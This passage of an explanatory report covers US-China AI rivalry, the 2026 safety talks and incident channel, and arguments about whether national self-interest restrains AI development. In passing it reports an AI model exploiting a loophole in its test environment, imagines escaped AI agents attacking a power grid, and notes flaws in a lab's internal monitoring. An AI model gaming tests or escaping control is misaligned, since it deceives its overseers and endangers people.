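If Xu is right, self-interest will restrain a country only once it has nearly caught up. Until then, it would have good reason to hurry, and its developers might have little time to learn from their first serious accident before building something much more powerful.

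Some evidence counts against his view. Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment. A Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open models and found early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Chinese developers can also read about OpenAI's accidents, although these may persuade them less than accidents of their own would.

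Chinese officials are suspicious of American calls to slow down. Asked about them in September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Experts interviewed by Qi for state media went further, saying the American debate was about containing China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

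Amodei made that charge easier to believe by calling for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chips for China. A Chinese official could read his proposal as a plan to preserve the American lead and still believe that AI might escape human control.

The newsletter writer Hanania asks why China's government, which readily suppresses other possible harms, has not slowed AI research. Officials may think the danger is remote, or that the Communist Party can control the technology. Thorbecke expects the party's fear of losing power to make it cautious about autonomous machines, but so far Beijing has not slowed the development of more powerful models.

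### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In May 2026, the US and China held their first official talks on AI since 2024. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that observers still did not know what would count as an incident or who would respond on each side.

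A hotline could still help. If an American company's escaped AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But China might not answer. Beijing declined a Pentagon crisis call in 2023 after an alleged spy balloon crossed the United States.

Bessent had expected the next round, in Shenzhen in November, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. The published results fell short of that. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, with trade and Iran also on the agenda. According to China's official summary, the countries should work together to keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global rules.

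The clearest result came from Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Tegmark would expect this kind of agreement, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war without his approval. It could make Brundage's "flash war" less likely. But it concerns how armies use AI, so a company could fully comply while training a system that nobody could control.

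Bessent drew much the same distinction, telling CNBC that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Why might self-interest not be enough?

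A leader who does not believe in a danger has no selfish reason to avoid it. Trump's doubts show how much the argument that AGI's builders will hold back to protect themselves depends on what leaders believe, even if the danger is real. The evidence may also arrive gradually, through accidents caused by problems that companies then fix, and each fix could make the next accident look manageable.

A company also has less reason for caution than its country does, because the company collects most of the profit while other people bear much of the damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects to earn $10 billion from a model with a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $30 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore at most $5 billion, so it can still expect to profit from releasing the model.

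If half the damage would fall on the company's own country, that country's expected loss is $15 billion. A selfish government should then stop the release, even if the whole $10 billion profit stayed in the country. National self-interest can therefore justify a binding rule when the company's self-interest would not lead it to hold back.

Restraint is also hard for a rival to see. OpenAI announced its pauses, but outsiders had no easy way to check which runs had stopped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and had not verified its repairs. Anthropic disclosed its April freeze more than four months later. A Chinese official who wanted to respond to American restraint would have had little evidence of it beyond the companies' word.

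American officials also know little about Chinese restraint. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian, a GovAI researcher who studies AI development and regulation in China, as saying that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many people in the West realize. One reason they don't realize this is that Chinese researchers use different terms for the work. A country could therefore miss both its rival's progress and its rival's precautions.

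### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei's plan depends on the United States having a large enough lead to slow down safely. Qian doubts that American policymakers will ever feel their lead is large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She infers from American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

Qian thinks tests of AI ability have less influence on this feeling than six beliefs about China's advantages, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three concern what goes into AI:

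- **Talent.** China has many science graduates, and some prominent researchers have returned from America. Qian answers that most stay in the United States, and that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.
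- **Data.** China's government can collect enormous amounts of information. But American and Chinese companies begin training on largely the same internet text, and raw data is hard to turn into the specialized material that later training needs.

The other three beliefs are that China leads in making money from AI, in the use of its freely downloadable models, and in spreading AI through its economy. People who hold them fear that if America slows down, it will lose its one advantage while China keeps the others. Qian replies that many of the supposed advantages matter little for building the most capable models, and that people often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

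The best reply to Qian is that nobody can measure the United States' lead over China precisely. Estimates range from two or three months to about nine. If the United States slowed down by six months because it believed it was seven months ahead, and the true lead was three months, China would finish three months ahead. It is therefore sensible to want some margin for error. A country that uses AI more widely could also become richer and stronger without having the best models.

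But someone who wants a margin for error can say how large it should be. If officials have a seven-month lead and think their estimate could be wrong by four months, they could accept a three-month slowdown. If they want the largest possible lead, no lead will be large enough for them to slow down.

Trump's behaviour gives each side some support. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks with China, which suggests that a comfortable lead can make talks easier. But in September Trump used the same lead as a reason not to slow down. He said people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and added, "and we're going to keep it that way".

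### Did national standards come first?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark predicted that countries would first adopt their own standards and later align them. Two years on, events have not followed that order very closely, as the two governments have opened talks about AI risks while the United States still has no binding national standard for frontier models.

China comes closer to Tegmark's first step, since it already reviews chatbots before release and plans a broader law. But that review mostly controls what chatbots say to the public. Neither country requires developers to prove they can control an AGI before building one.

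Something like Tegmark's second step has happened on a small scale within the United States. California passed a law for its own reasons, and New York and Illinois then copied much of it, though no agreement required them to. However, all three laws rely mainly on disclosure, which falls far short of the proof of control that Tegmark wants. American states also have less to fear from one another than the United States and China do.
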